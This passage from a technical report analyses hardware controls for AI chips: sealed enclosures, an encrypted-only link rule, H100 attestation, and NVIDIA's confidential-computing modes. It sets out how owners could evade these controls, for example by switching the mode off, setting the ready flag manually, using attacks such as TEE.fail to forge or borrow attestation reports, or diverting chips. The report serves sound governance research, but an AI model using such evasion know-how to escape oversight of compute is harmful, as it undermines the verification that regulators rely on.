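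AI accelerators are also harder to enclose than cryptographic devices because they produce so much heat. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* puts an NVL72 rack at about 120 to 140 kilowatts, with mandatory liquid cooling. Either air or liquid has to carry the heat through the enclosure wall, or the wall itself has to conduct it. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. For liquid, a sealed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

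Maintenance is another difficulty. Meta's training run for Llama 3 stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed hardware problems. At that rate, a group of 72 accelerators would have a hardware fault about every five weeks, and a group of eight every ten or eleven months. Some of these faults would require a repair, but Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, so they suggest including spare accelerators. Spares are easier to include in an NVL72, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in Google's grid of directly connected chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between other chips.

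Some of these difficulties favor a larger enclosure and others a smaller one. A rack-sized enclosure is quicker to design and keeps NVLink inside, but it is more likely to contain a failed part. It also has more surface to attack, and a single successful breach frees 72 accelerators that already have fast links to one another.

An online post, *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, is more pessimistic. It argues that deciding when to destroy the chip is much harder than destroying it. If the air conditioning fails, the sensors might register the heat as an attack, but making them less sensitive would give attackers more room to experiment. An attacker could also keep sabotaging the air conditioning until the company tired of replacing its accelerators and gave up on tamper protection. A fault in the lock could prevent technicians from opening the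 enclosure to fix the lock. The post concludes that a state with easy access to the devices would have little trouble defeating such protections.

Another question in the post is whether the protection would survive if an attacker obtained the full design. This is a difficulty for flexHEG because its design is supposed to be open source, so that rival states can check it for backdoors. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that makers of secure hardware commonly rely on keeping their designs secret. A state that helped design the enclosure could also add a subtle weakness to exploit later.

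The enclosure still has some use. Ansari argues that even states would struggle to attack thousands of chips one by one, and considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious danger. Ansari therefore recommends making tampering evident instead of trying to prevent it completely. According to the sceptical post, noticing a breach in a monitored data centre would likewise probably be much easier than preventing one. But such evidence would not stop an adversary willing to act openly.

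### Using both protections

A designer could seal the accelerator in an enclosure and also apply the encrypted-only rule. The combinations would work out as follows.

| | Accelerator refuses unguarded links | Accelerator accepts any link |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure intact | All traffic passes through the guard | All traffic passes through the guard |
| Enclosure opened, accelerator disabled | The owner gains nothing | The owner gains nothing |
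| Enclosure opened, accelerator survives | The accelerator stays idle unless the owner also defeats the refusal | The owner has a working, unguarded accelerator |

The enclosure is most valuable when the firmware fails. A software flaw or a stolen signing key could affect every accelerator of one type at once, without anyone touching the hardware. The traffic would still pass through the guards if the enclosures stayed closed. An attacker who targets the enclosures has to defeat them one by one.

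The firmware rule helps when the enclosure fails, and also when an accelerator never had one. A smuggler might divert accelerators after they leave the factory but before they are sealed in enclosures. If the rule was in force when they left the factory, they would still be idle on arrival. The rule would also make repairs less risky, because an accelerator removed from its enclosure would not work without a guard.

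This benefit depends on each handshake using a new random number. Otherwise, as a commenter on the sceptical post points out, an attacker could record the signal that lets the GPU run, remove the chip that sent it, and replay the signal.

The two protections are not fully independent. Once an enclosure is open, the owner can also physically attack the accelerator's start-up process, so the refusal has to withstand the kind of attack that the enclosure was meant to prevent. Even Petrie, who designed the security blocks to withstand such attacks, lists a secure enclosure among the defences.

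*SL5 Standard for AI Security* already combines the two kinds of protection. Besides encrypted links, it calls for shielded rack enclosures and accelerators that run only authorised, signed code. But it is meant to keep out thieves, and for a guard that restricts the operator, both protections would have to work against the people who maintain the machines.

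## The case for proof and inspection instead of refusal

The encrypted-only rule and the sealed enclosure are both meant to make a bypass fail, but many agreements need only weaker protection. If the parties can detect a violation and respond before the violator benefits, the risk of discovery may be enough to deter cheating. An accelerator could then accept plaintext links, as long as a Verifier could find out if the accelerator's owner had used one.

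### When detection is enough

Petrie and Aarne distinguish guarantees about past workloads from guarantees about future ones. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a guarantee about the past, such as proof that last month's training runs stayed below a limit. A guarantee about the future must hold even if the owner changes their mind, so the device must be able to block work or disable itself.

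Aarne and Petrie consider how verification without enforcement would work between states. Owners would use their accelerators as they liked, and other governments would ask for evidence of what they had done. The hardware would not stop violations or force owners to hand over the evidence. Compliance would depend on outside threats, such as ending chip sales, and Aarne and Petrie concede that such threats are least likely to work on the actors most likely to misuse AI.

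They also see little benefit in adding enforcement to only a few data centres, because an owner willing to break the rules openly would move the work to accelerators without guards. Verification can be stable between rivals if both want it and each can stop cooperating when the other does.

Proof after the fact suits limits on training better than rules about where a model may be sent, because training violations take longer to do damage. DeepSeek's V3 took 56 days to train, so a Verifier who received daily reports could object to such a run while most of the run remained. Copying even a large model off an accelerator over PCIe takes only seconds, and no later response can retrieve the copy.

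A violation that needs many chips is also easier to discover. Suppose inspectors examine a random fraction *p* of an owner's accelerators, the owner has altered *n* of them, and an examination always reveals the alteration. The chance of finding at least one is then about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie apply this formula to new devices and calculate that a laboratory testing one in a thousand has a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices. If inspectors examined 1% of the accelerators in use, they would have a 95% chance of catching an owner who had altered 300, but only a 1% chance of catching an owner who had altered one, which may be enough to steal a model.

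*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes firmware security features with a similarly limited aim, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work. Chips would regularly confirm to a trusted authority that nobody had tampered with them, and would stop working if they could not. These features would be used alongside export controls and visits by enforcement officers.

### Attestation on the H100

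The accelerator contributes attestation to such a system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how attestation works on the H100 by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the chip. In ordinary use, the checks run in a confidential virtual machine, a protected environment on the host's processor that even the host's administrator should be unable to read. They rely on certificates, signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

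1. During manufacture, each H100 receives a unique secret, the device identity key, burned into its fuses. NVIDIA signs a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, it computes hashes of certain firmware and mixes these measurements with a fused secret. The result is a second key pair, the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for it.
3. The verifying software collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key through the device, the provisioner and the model to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies two of them and NVIDIA's driver the other three. The software replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has compromised the driver.
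4. The software checks the signatures in the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The software then requests the report itself. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the process, the GPU includes the verifier's random number in the report, so an old report will not pass as a new one. The report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, firmware that the GPU uses to start. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key.
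6. The software downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Because the attestation key depends on the firmware, altered firmware should produce a different key and be unable to sign as the approved version. This relies on the same root of trust as secure boot. If an attacker could extract the fused secret, or make the chip measure one version and run another, the report would be false. With attestation, the manufacturer does not have to write a new refusal into the firmware, but the Verifier still has to trust the accelerator's start-up process.

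If all the checks succeed, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work. Under an AI agreement, however, the owner may also be the user and would be approving its own accelerator, so the report would have to go to an outside Verifier, who would repeat the checks independently.

That Verifier would still depend on NVIDIA for the certificates, the revocation list and the reference values. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists this trust in the manufacturer's keys among the limits of NVIDIA's system. A government might hesitate to trust a manufacturer in a rival country.

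### What a report could show about the links

The report can show fairly directly which firmware version is running, but only at the moment it is produced. An owner could answer a request, restart the accelerator with other firmware, and restore the approved version before the next request. To detect this, the Verifier would have to request reports at unpredictable times, or keep open a session that ends whenever the accelerator restarts.

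A report can also show whether an H100 is in confidential-computing mode, which encrypts its PCIe traffic. But according to Gu and colleagues, the H100's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, leaves NVLink unencrypted for performance. On the newer Blackwell GPUs, confidential computing covers NVLink too, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The Verifier must therefore know which mode and chip generation a report refers to.

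An accelerator's report that every link is encrypted would not show that a guard is at the other end. To show that, the accelerator could include the guard's public key in its report, or the guard could check the accelerator and send the Verifier a report on both.

The Verifier can learn from the firmware version what the accelerator is running, but it would also need the ratchet value to know which older versions the accelerator refuses to run. If an accelerator runs version 9 but its ratchet stands at 3, the owner could later return to version 4. Gu and colleagues don't mention a ratchet value among the report's contents, though NVIDIA could presumably add one as a measured component and publish the acceptable values.

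Much else about the H100 remains unconfirmed because most of the relevant firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA talk attributed attestation to one security processor on the chip and NVIDIA's patents to another. They consider the discrepancy harmless, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but could not observe how the chip's processors start one another. They also scanned about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers. In confidential-computing mode, 1,042 still returned values to the host, and no public documentation explains what they all do. A report that matches every reference value therefore shows that the accelerator is running firmware NVIDIA approved, but an audit is needed to check whether that firmware closes every route around a guard.

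### Making keys conditional on a report

A report by itself does not restrain the owner, but other parties can demand one before they provide something the owner needs. This is already commercial practice. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes its use for secrets that several machines share and need again after a restart. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes session keys that a Blackwell GPU releases only after the attestation chain passes its checks.

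In a governed cluster, each accelerator or guard could require a new report from its neighbours before sending them a session key. An accelerator with unapproved firmware would receive no key, so it could not read the others' traffic. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly proposes that chips connect only to an approved list of other chips. But this approach has the same weakness as refusal by guards, because an owner who removes the check from every accelerator in a group can still use them together.

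A licensing authority could control accelerators that work alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing an accelerator's operating licence only when auditors have evidence that its recent use followed the rules. If licences lasted about six days, as in Petrie's offline licensing example, an owner who stopped providing evidence could continue for no longer than that. Requiring this evidence would limit future use without new hardware. However, the scheme works only if the accelerator stops when its licence runs out, so it still depends on a refusal in firmware.

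Withholding a key to encrypted data avoids this dependence, because an accelerator cannot run a model it cannot decrypt, whatever its firmware allows. Aarne and Petrie discuss states sharing a model in this way, so that the recipient can use it privately without extracting its weights. But the method works only for data that the accelerator's owner does not already have in readable form. A developer training its own model on its own data needs no key, so withholding keys is better suited to protecting a borrowed model than to limiting training.

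The recipient must also lose the key when the accelerator restarts. Otherwise an owner could obtain it with approved firmware and then use it with altered firmware. Gu and colleagues read NVIDIA's patents as suggesting that the H100 can delete its session keys and wipe its memory during a reset, before other devices can access that memory.

### A silent accelerator

Attestation can confirm what an owner declares, but it is much weaker evidence about what the owner leaves out. Petrie and Aarne describe systems from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that are meant to prove how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a session key signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check that the training run took place as declared, but the owner could still run other software at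 other times and keep no record.

If an accelerator sends no report, the Verifier cannot tell whether it is broken, switched off or in breach of the agreement. Some missing reports are normal, since a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would have about six hardware faults a day at the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.

Most of those accelerators would return to service, but permanent losses could hide a diversion. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might let some chips "go missing", move them to a secret data centre and blame ordinary losses. Suppose the owner of 100,000 accelerators loses 1% of them a year. By reporting 2%, the owner could divert 1,000 a year, perhaps enough to train a model like V3 within a few months.

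Aarne and Petrie propose several ways to investigate silence:

- a registry of who owns each device and where it is, with random visits to confirm the entries;
- a trusted facility that destroys failed devices;
- logs of when each device was off, with an explanation for every gap;
- tamper-resistant cameras in the data centre;
- approximate checks of each device's location.

An agreement would also need a deadline after which an accelerator that has not reported counts as a violation until an inspector has seen it. A short deadline would punish honest owners for breakdowns, but extending it would give dishonest owners more time to use the accelerator. Enforcement in the hardware would ease this problem because it would still block forbidden work on a missing accelerator. Aarne and Petrie think putting such enforcement on all relevant chips could reduce or even eliminate the need to track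 who owns each device.

Records of nearly all the work in a data centre can still limit how much the owner could be hiding. If the records account for 98% of the available time on 10,000 accelerators, the undeclared work cannot exceed what 200 of them could do. This limit covers only the accelerators that the Verifier knows about. Finding any others depends on inspectors, supply-chain records and intelligence agencies.

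### Forged and borrowed reports

A false report could mislead a Verifier more than no report would. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access could extract attestation keys from fully updated servers with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the systems that protect confidential virtual machines. The attack, called TEE.fail, could then use those keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation (The Hacker News, 2025). Both companies treat such physical attacks as outside what their products should withstand. AMD said it planned no mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel said its position had not changed (*TEE.fail*, 2025).

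That position leaves a serious gap for AI agreements, because the owner always has physical access. The researchers said their attack would let someone run AI workloads without the protections that attestation is supposed to confirm. The attack also appears to cost little per machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays a description of it as cheap, simple and complete in three minutes. It also requires control of the server's operating system, but an owner has that too. Having to repeat the attack on thousands of servers would therefore be a weak deterrent.

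The keys in these accounts came from the host's processor. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the researchers explained that NVIDIA's system uses the confidential virtual machine as its anchor of trust. A guard or a remote Verifier that checked the accelerator directly might avoid this dependence, but the accelerator's own keys would then have to withstand attacks by an owner with the same physical access.

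In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another attack on both Intel's and AMD's systems. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two attacks on AMD's systems. One of them, Mior, lets an attacker forge attestation reports.

An owner might also present a genuine report from another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research into this problem led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client can check a legitimate server and still send its encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented this. Affected products include Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

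Under an AI agreement, an unaltered accelerator could supply the attestation report for an altered one. Each H100 has its own identity key, so a Verifier with a registry could require a separate report from every chip and reject duplicates. But a registered accelerator could send a valid report while an unregistered one beside it did the forbidden work. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out that NVIDIA's attestation also does not show where a machine is.

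Researchers have proposed defences against both problems. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a key specific to one machine to confirm that the evidence comes from the machine that received the Verifier's request. This addresses borrowed reports, but an attacker who can extract keys from the hardware might defeat it. For physical attacks, *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines, on the reasoning that attackers would struggle to reach hardware in a tightly guarded data centre. That helps a customer who trusts the data centre's operator, but if the operator is the Prover, the Verifier would be relying on security controlled by the party it suspects.

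Petrie and Aarne had reached a similar judgement before TEE.fail. They thought that attested software would probably not withstand sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, but might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a large effort to defeat it. Between states, they suggested using it alongside evidence of tampering, intelligence work and additional sensors while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware. An international inspectorate could also control access to the site, which would make physical attacks on attestation much harder and let its staff check the cables directly.

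## Whether any accelerator refuses plaintext today

No accelerator on sale appears to accept only encrypted links. NVIDIA's recent GPUs come closest, because they have a confidential-computing mode that encrypts their traffic and blocks the host from accessing their memory. But the machine's administrator decides whether to turn that mode on, and the GPU works just as well without it.

### The settings and who controls them

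The H100 and its successors have a confidential computing mode that can be set to off, on or devtools. Gu and colleagues describe how an administrator on the host can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory when the mode is off. When it is on, the GPU and a confidential virtual machine on the host encrypt the data they exchange over PCIe. A firewall in the GPU also hides most of the GPU's registers and memory from the rest of the host.

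*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes devtools as a setting for programmers tuning their code. It keeps the encryption but reopens the GPU's performance counters, which the "on" setting disables because they could reveal what the GPU is doing. A guard that relied on those counters to measure computation could not read them in the "on" setting. Devtools would make them available, but a GPU in that setting fails attestation, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025).

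Protected PCIe is a separate mode for servers with eight GPUs from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one confidential virtual machine.

The GPU can store its confidential computing setting in a small attached memory chip, and a change takes effect at the next reset. An administrator can change the setting through NVIDIA's software on the host or through the server's management controller. In NVIDIA's threat model, a hostile operator has access to both. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on the same eight GPUs, first with the mode on and then with it off, and the GPUs did the work in both cases.

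A customer is still well protected, because it can withhold the key to its model until an attestation report shows that the mode is on. If the cloud provider later turns the mode off, the GPU must first reset, which wipes its memory and destroys the session keys.

An owner running its own model needs no key from anyone. It can turn the mode off, reset the GPU, reload the model and keep running it over plaintext links.

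NVIDIA did not try to stop operators from turning off the mode. Its design assumes that a hostile operator can cut off a customer at any time, for example by disconnecting the power, and treats such interruptions as out of scope. An operator who turns off the mode only interrupts a customer's service, but escapes the control of a government that relies on a guard.

With the mode on, NVIDIA's driver refuses work until someone sets a "ready" flag, normally after attestation succeeds. But users can also set the flag by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The driver runs on the host, and part of it is open source, so an owner could presumably remove the check.

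The GPU itself is stricter about restarting a session. If the driver shuts down and destroys the session keys, the GPU will not start a new session until a reset has wiped the GPU, according to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025). This resembles the last stage of the encrypted-only rule, in which the accelerator closes its links after a failure. But the owner can use the same reset to turn the mode off.

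### Which side proves its identity

Under the encrypted-only rule, the accelerator checks what is at the other end of the link, whereas in NVIDIA's design the host's side checks the GPU.

The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The driver opens the exchange and the GPU responds. They agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if someone else can read every message. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the H100 and the driver derive from this secret, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out. The GPU proves its identity through attestation.

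Neither Gu and colleagues nor Nertney and Mandakolathur mention a certificate or signature that the host must show the GPU. If their accounts are complete, the GPU can check that it is dealing with the same party throughout a session but cannot identify that party, so it would accept a server belonging to the owner as readily as a guard.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the host has to prove its state to the customer before the customer releases any secrets. An online service checks measurements of the protected environment on the host's processor together with the GPU's report, and the GPU plays no part in the decision to release the secrets.

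This one-sided check is reasonable for confidential computing. A GPU that has just reset contains none of the customer's secrets, so a stranger connecting to it does little harm. The customer decides later whether to send any secrets.

A manufacturer could make the GPU check the guard without a new protocol, because SPDM has an option for mutual authentication, in which the device also verifies the other side's certificate. The GPU would need a trusted public key for approved guards and firmware that stops when the check fails. The manufacturer would also have to remove the "off" setting, or the owner could avoid the check.

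### What the H100 leaves in plaintext

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University studied how much of the H100's traffic the mode covers. To get around the closed firmware, they added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and loaded a modified encryption library to see when the closed parts used it. They also dumped memory that the host and GPU share, and compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents.

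To measure how much of the GPU the host could still read, they ran a program that scanned, four bytes at a time, the whole 16-megabyte window through which the host reaches the control registers. With the mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and the remaining 1,042 positions, about 0.02%, still returned a value.

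The 99.78% figure makes the firewall look more effective than the test can show, because most of those positions had returned only errors before. The fall in the number that returned a value, from about 333,000 to 1,042, is more informative. The program only read the registers, so the test does not show how many of them the host could still change.

Gu and colleagues then traced the data and identified six paths between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both can access. The sender encrypts the data and places it in the buffer, and the receiver retrieves and decrypts it. The PCIe link itself does not encrypt data, so anything the sender has not encrypted crosses it in plaintext.

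| Data path | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's system processor | Encrypted contents | Headers, sequence numbers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted contents | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Encrypted contents, with signed set-up commands | Queue positions and progress signals in the set-up channel |
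| Erasure of freed memory | Signed commands | The commands and the signals that report completion |
| Calculations through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Probably encryption and signatures | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The exposed headers are among the more serious findings. An attacker on the host can easily locate them by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address, as the table of header addresses does. The attacker can then track the driver's commands and, by changing the queue positions, may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The encryption still prevents the attacker from rewriting a command. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting this information too.

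These leaks matter mainly to customers. For a guard, it matters more that the H100 does not reject all plaintext, even with the mode on. It accepts plaintext queue positions, and a small part of its memory stays open to outside access. It requires encryption or a signature only for certain contents.

The study covers only part of the system. The server had eight H100s, but its software did not support the multi-GPU mode, so the researchers gave the virtual machine only one GPU and could not test NVLink. They used versions 550 and 570 of NVIDIA's driver, but version 595 was in use by June 2026. They could only infer the workings of the CUDA path, which carries the models, training data and programs that a guard would most need to control.

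### Coverage from Hopper to Vera Rubin

On Hopper, confidential mode leaves NVLink, the fastest link, unencrypted. A virtual machine in the ordinary confidential mode can use only one GPU, so that GPU exchanges no data with others. Protected PCIe lets eight GPUs work together, but NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance.

Blackwell, the next generation, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. The software to use them took longer. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs exchange encrypted data, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine.

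In a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user reported that NVLink disappeared when they gave a confidential virtual machine eight GPUs, and a reply promised support in a later release. A user then confirmed that encryption worked across eight B200s with driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists NVLink encryption for the B200 and the newer B300, still with a limit of eight GPUs.

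That limit covers a typical server but not a rack of 72 GPUs. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat describes as the first rack-scale system to offer confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. It encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's partners would start offering it in the second half of 2026.

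Encryption across the rack would remove one technical obstacle to the encrypted-only rule, but would not by itself put a guard on any of the links. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain that keeps models, training data and prompts isolated. An owner who controls the whole domain can still run any job inside it, even if every link is encrypted.

NVIDIA has since extended the service to whole servers rented by one customer. Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported the launch of Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October. The product lets developers of leading AI models run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres while protecting the models and data. It does not restrict a developer that operates its own servers.

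Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 compared the options in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The post also says that Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, each with its own security architecture. If only NVIDIA implemented a rule, some developers could therefore avoid it by using other companies' chips that they already use.

### Encryption in the PCIe link itself

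Two industry standards could replace the staging buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) moves encryption into the PCIe ports, which encrypt and authenticate traffic as they send it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets the conditions under which a confidential virtual machine, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), can trust a device enough to give it direct access to private memory.

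In outline, the two standards work together as follows:

1. A trusted manager on the host's processor contacts a security manager in the device and opens an SPDM session.
2. The host's manager checks the device's identity and firmware measurements, and passes the evidence to the virtual machine.
3. The two sides set up IDE keys, and the device locks the configuration of the interface it is offering.
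4. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the interface starts running. Its packets carry a mark that identifies them as trusted traffic.

TDISP requires a kind of stop when encryption fails. It defines four states for an interface: unlocked, locked, running and error. A running interface enters the error state if it loses its encrypted stream or if someone changes its locked configuration, and it must then protect the virtual machine's data. But the host can return it to the unlocked state, in which it can work as an ordinary PCIe device without encryption, so the owner can still use the chip. Under TDISP, as in NVIDIA's current mode, the host verifies the device, whereas the encrypted-only rule needs the device to verify a guard.

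IDE could even make it harder for a guard to inspect traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU has to let IDE traffic flow through. A guard in the same position would receive only encrypted packets. To inspect them, it would have to be an endpoint, with one encrypted connection to the host and another to the accelerator.

NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Data for another server goes to the host's processor first, so a guard in the network card receives only what the host passes on. If both the GPU and the card supported TDISP, they could exchange data directly within the protected environment, and the card would be better placed to act as the accelerator's authenticated partner.

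Support is arriving in stages. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication. In June, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still treated TDISP as a future improvement on the system it tested.

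The table compares NVIDIA's current mode with the stages of the encrypted-only rule.

| Stage of the rule | NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode |
|---|---|
| Check firmware at power-on | Secure boot checks NVIDIA's signatures |
| Keep links closed to work | The GPU sets up a session before starting its main control firmware, but only with the mode on |
| Make the other device prove its identity | The GPU proves its identity, with no published requirement for the host to do so |
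| Load session keys | Separate keys for different engines and directions |
| Accept only authenticated traffic | Protection for most contents, but not for all control information; NVLink coverage depends on the generation |
| Close after a failure | No new session without a reset and wipe, but the owner can restart with the mode off |

Most of the cryptography therefore exists already. NVIDIA would have to add the check on the guard, remove the "off" setting and close the remaining plaintext paths. On a chip with suitable circuits, the first two changes might need only new firmware.

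### What encryption costs

An owner has more reason to bypass encryption if it slows the accelerator down. At the 75 operations per byte that Petrie and Aarne assume, encrypting NVLink traffic at full speed would take about 3.4% of an H100's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic (6.75 × 10¹³ out of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second). This figure is only a rough guide to scale, because most of that capacity is in matrix-multiplication circuits, which are poorly suited to encryption. It also leaves out delays. On Blackwell, dedicated circuits encrypt NVLink traffic, and the measured overhead comes mainly from starting work on the GPU and moving data between GPUs.

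Asad and Grunseid measured these performance penalties on a server with two Intel processors and eight B200s. They compared each workload with the mode on and off, using the same GPUs and identical disks. To turn the mode on, they set it on each GPU and ran the work in a confidential virtual machine. They restarted the machine between runs because leftover state could distort the results. One early run without this precaution showed a 16% penalty on a workload whose true penalty was 2%.

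Inference (running a finished model) lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput when well configured. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. A smaller model on a single GPU with unmodified software lost 34% to 39%, because the mode forced the GPU to wait each time it sent a result back to the host. With corrected software, the loss almost disappeared for another model on a single GPU.

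The researchers traced much of the slowdown on a single GPU to the commands that start work. Launching one small program on the GPU took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, the mode made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the host submitted the whole step as a single package. A guard that had to approve every command separately might cause a similar slowdown, so its designer would want it to approve large batches of work.

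Encryption slows NVLink more than the 3.4% estimate suggests. Bandwidth fell by about 11% to 18%, depending on how the GPUs copied the data, and the median delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. In a common operation that adds up results across GPUs, throughput fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. The paper reports this as a 10% loss, but its figures give about 16%.

PCIe slowed much more. Copies from the host to the GPU ran at 3.5 GB per second with the mode on and 51.6 GB per second with it off. In a separate test on one GPU, large transfers reached about 10 GB per second, with a single processor core doing the encryption. These speeds are tolerable when a model stays in the GPU's memory after loading, but they would slow any job that constantly moves data through the host.

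NVIDIA's own tests also found a modest slowdown for inference. With a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s, throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% for short inputs and by 1.0% to 3.6% for longer ones. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both may have an interest in reporting low figures. Still, the two sets of results agree fairly well, and Asad and Grunseid also published the much worse results for unmodified software.

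Training, the target of most proposed limits on computation, slows down more because the GPUs exchange more data. On eight B200s, training took 11% to 13% longer in two of the three configurations tested and 24% longer in the third, which used 8-bit arithmetic. At 11% to 13%, a 56-day run like DeepSeek's would take six or seven days longer, which an owner could save by turning the mode off.

The slowdown might be greater in a large cluster. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, while a leading model requires hundreds or thousands. With GPUDirect RDMA blocked, all traffic between those servers would have to take the slower route through their CPUs.

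## Whether altered firmware can be made to run

NVIDIA could bring its confidential-computing mode close to the encrypted-only rule, partly with new firmware. To escape the rule, an owner would then have to get the GPU to run either older firmware that lacks it, which rollback protection has to block, or altered firmware, which secure boot should block.

### How a recent NVIDIA GPU starts

Up to four processors take part in secure boot on an H100. Gu and colleagues list them in order, based on what an NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's developer forum: a CEC1736 chip (if present), the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2).

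The CEC1736, a small Microchip controller outside the GPU, verifies the FSP's firmware. The FSP, inside the GPU, verifies the same firmware again using code in its read-only memory (ROM). On a board with a CEC1736, altered FSP firmware therefore has to pass both checks.

The FSP starts as soon as the GPU receives power, without waiting for the host's processor. By the time the host loads its driver, the FSP has finished its own secure boot. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the exchange that follows on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. With some details from Gu and colleagues, it runs as follows:

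1. The driver repeatedly reads a status register until it shows that the FSP is ready.
2. The driver places two pieces of firmware for the GSP in the host's memory: a small loader and the main control firmware.
3. The driver sends the FSP a "Chain of Trust" message. This contains the loader's address, a 384-bit hash, a public key, a signature and the settings for starting the GSP.
4. The FSP copies the loader and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the loader starts.
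5. The loader copies the main control firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.
6. The FSP reports success or an error to the driver.

The public key in the third step comes from the driver, which the owner controls. If the FSP accepted any key, an owner could sign altered firmware and send the matching key. The FSP must therefore compare the key with something already in the chip, probably a fingerprint in its ROM or fuses. The documentation does not describe this comparison, although the whole chain depends on it.

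Once the GSP is running, it manages the GPU and negotiates session keys with the driver. For confidential computing, SEC2 decrypts incoming data and checks signed commands, and it appears to switch the mode on. SEC2 cannot encrypt, so other circuits, including the copy engines that move data in and out, encrypt what leaves the GPU.

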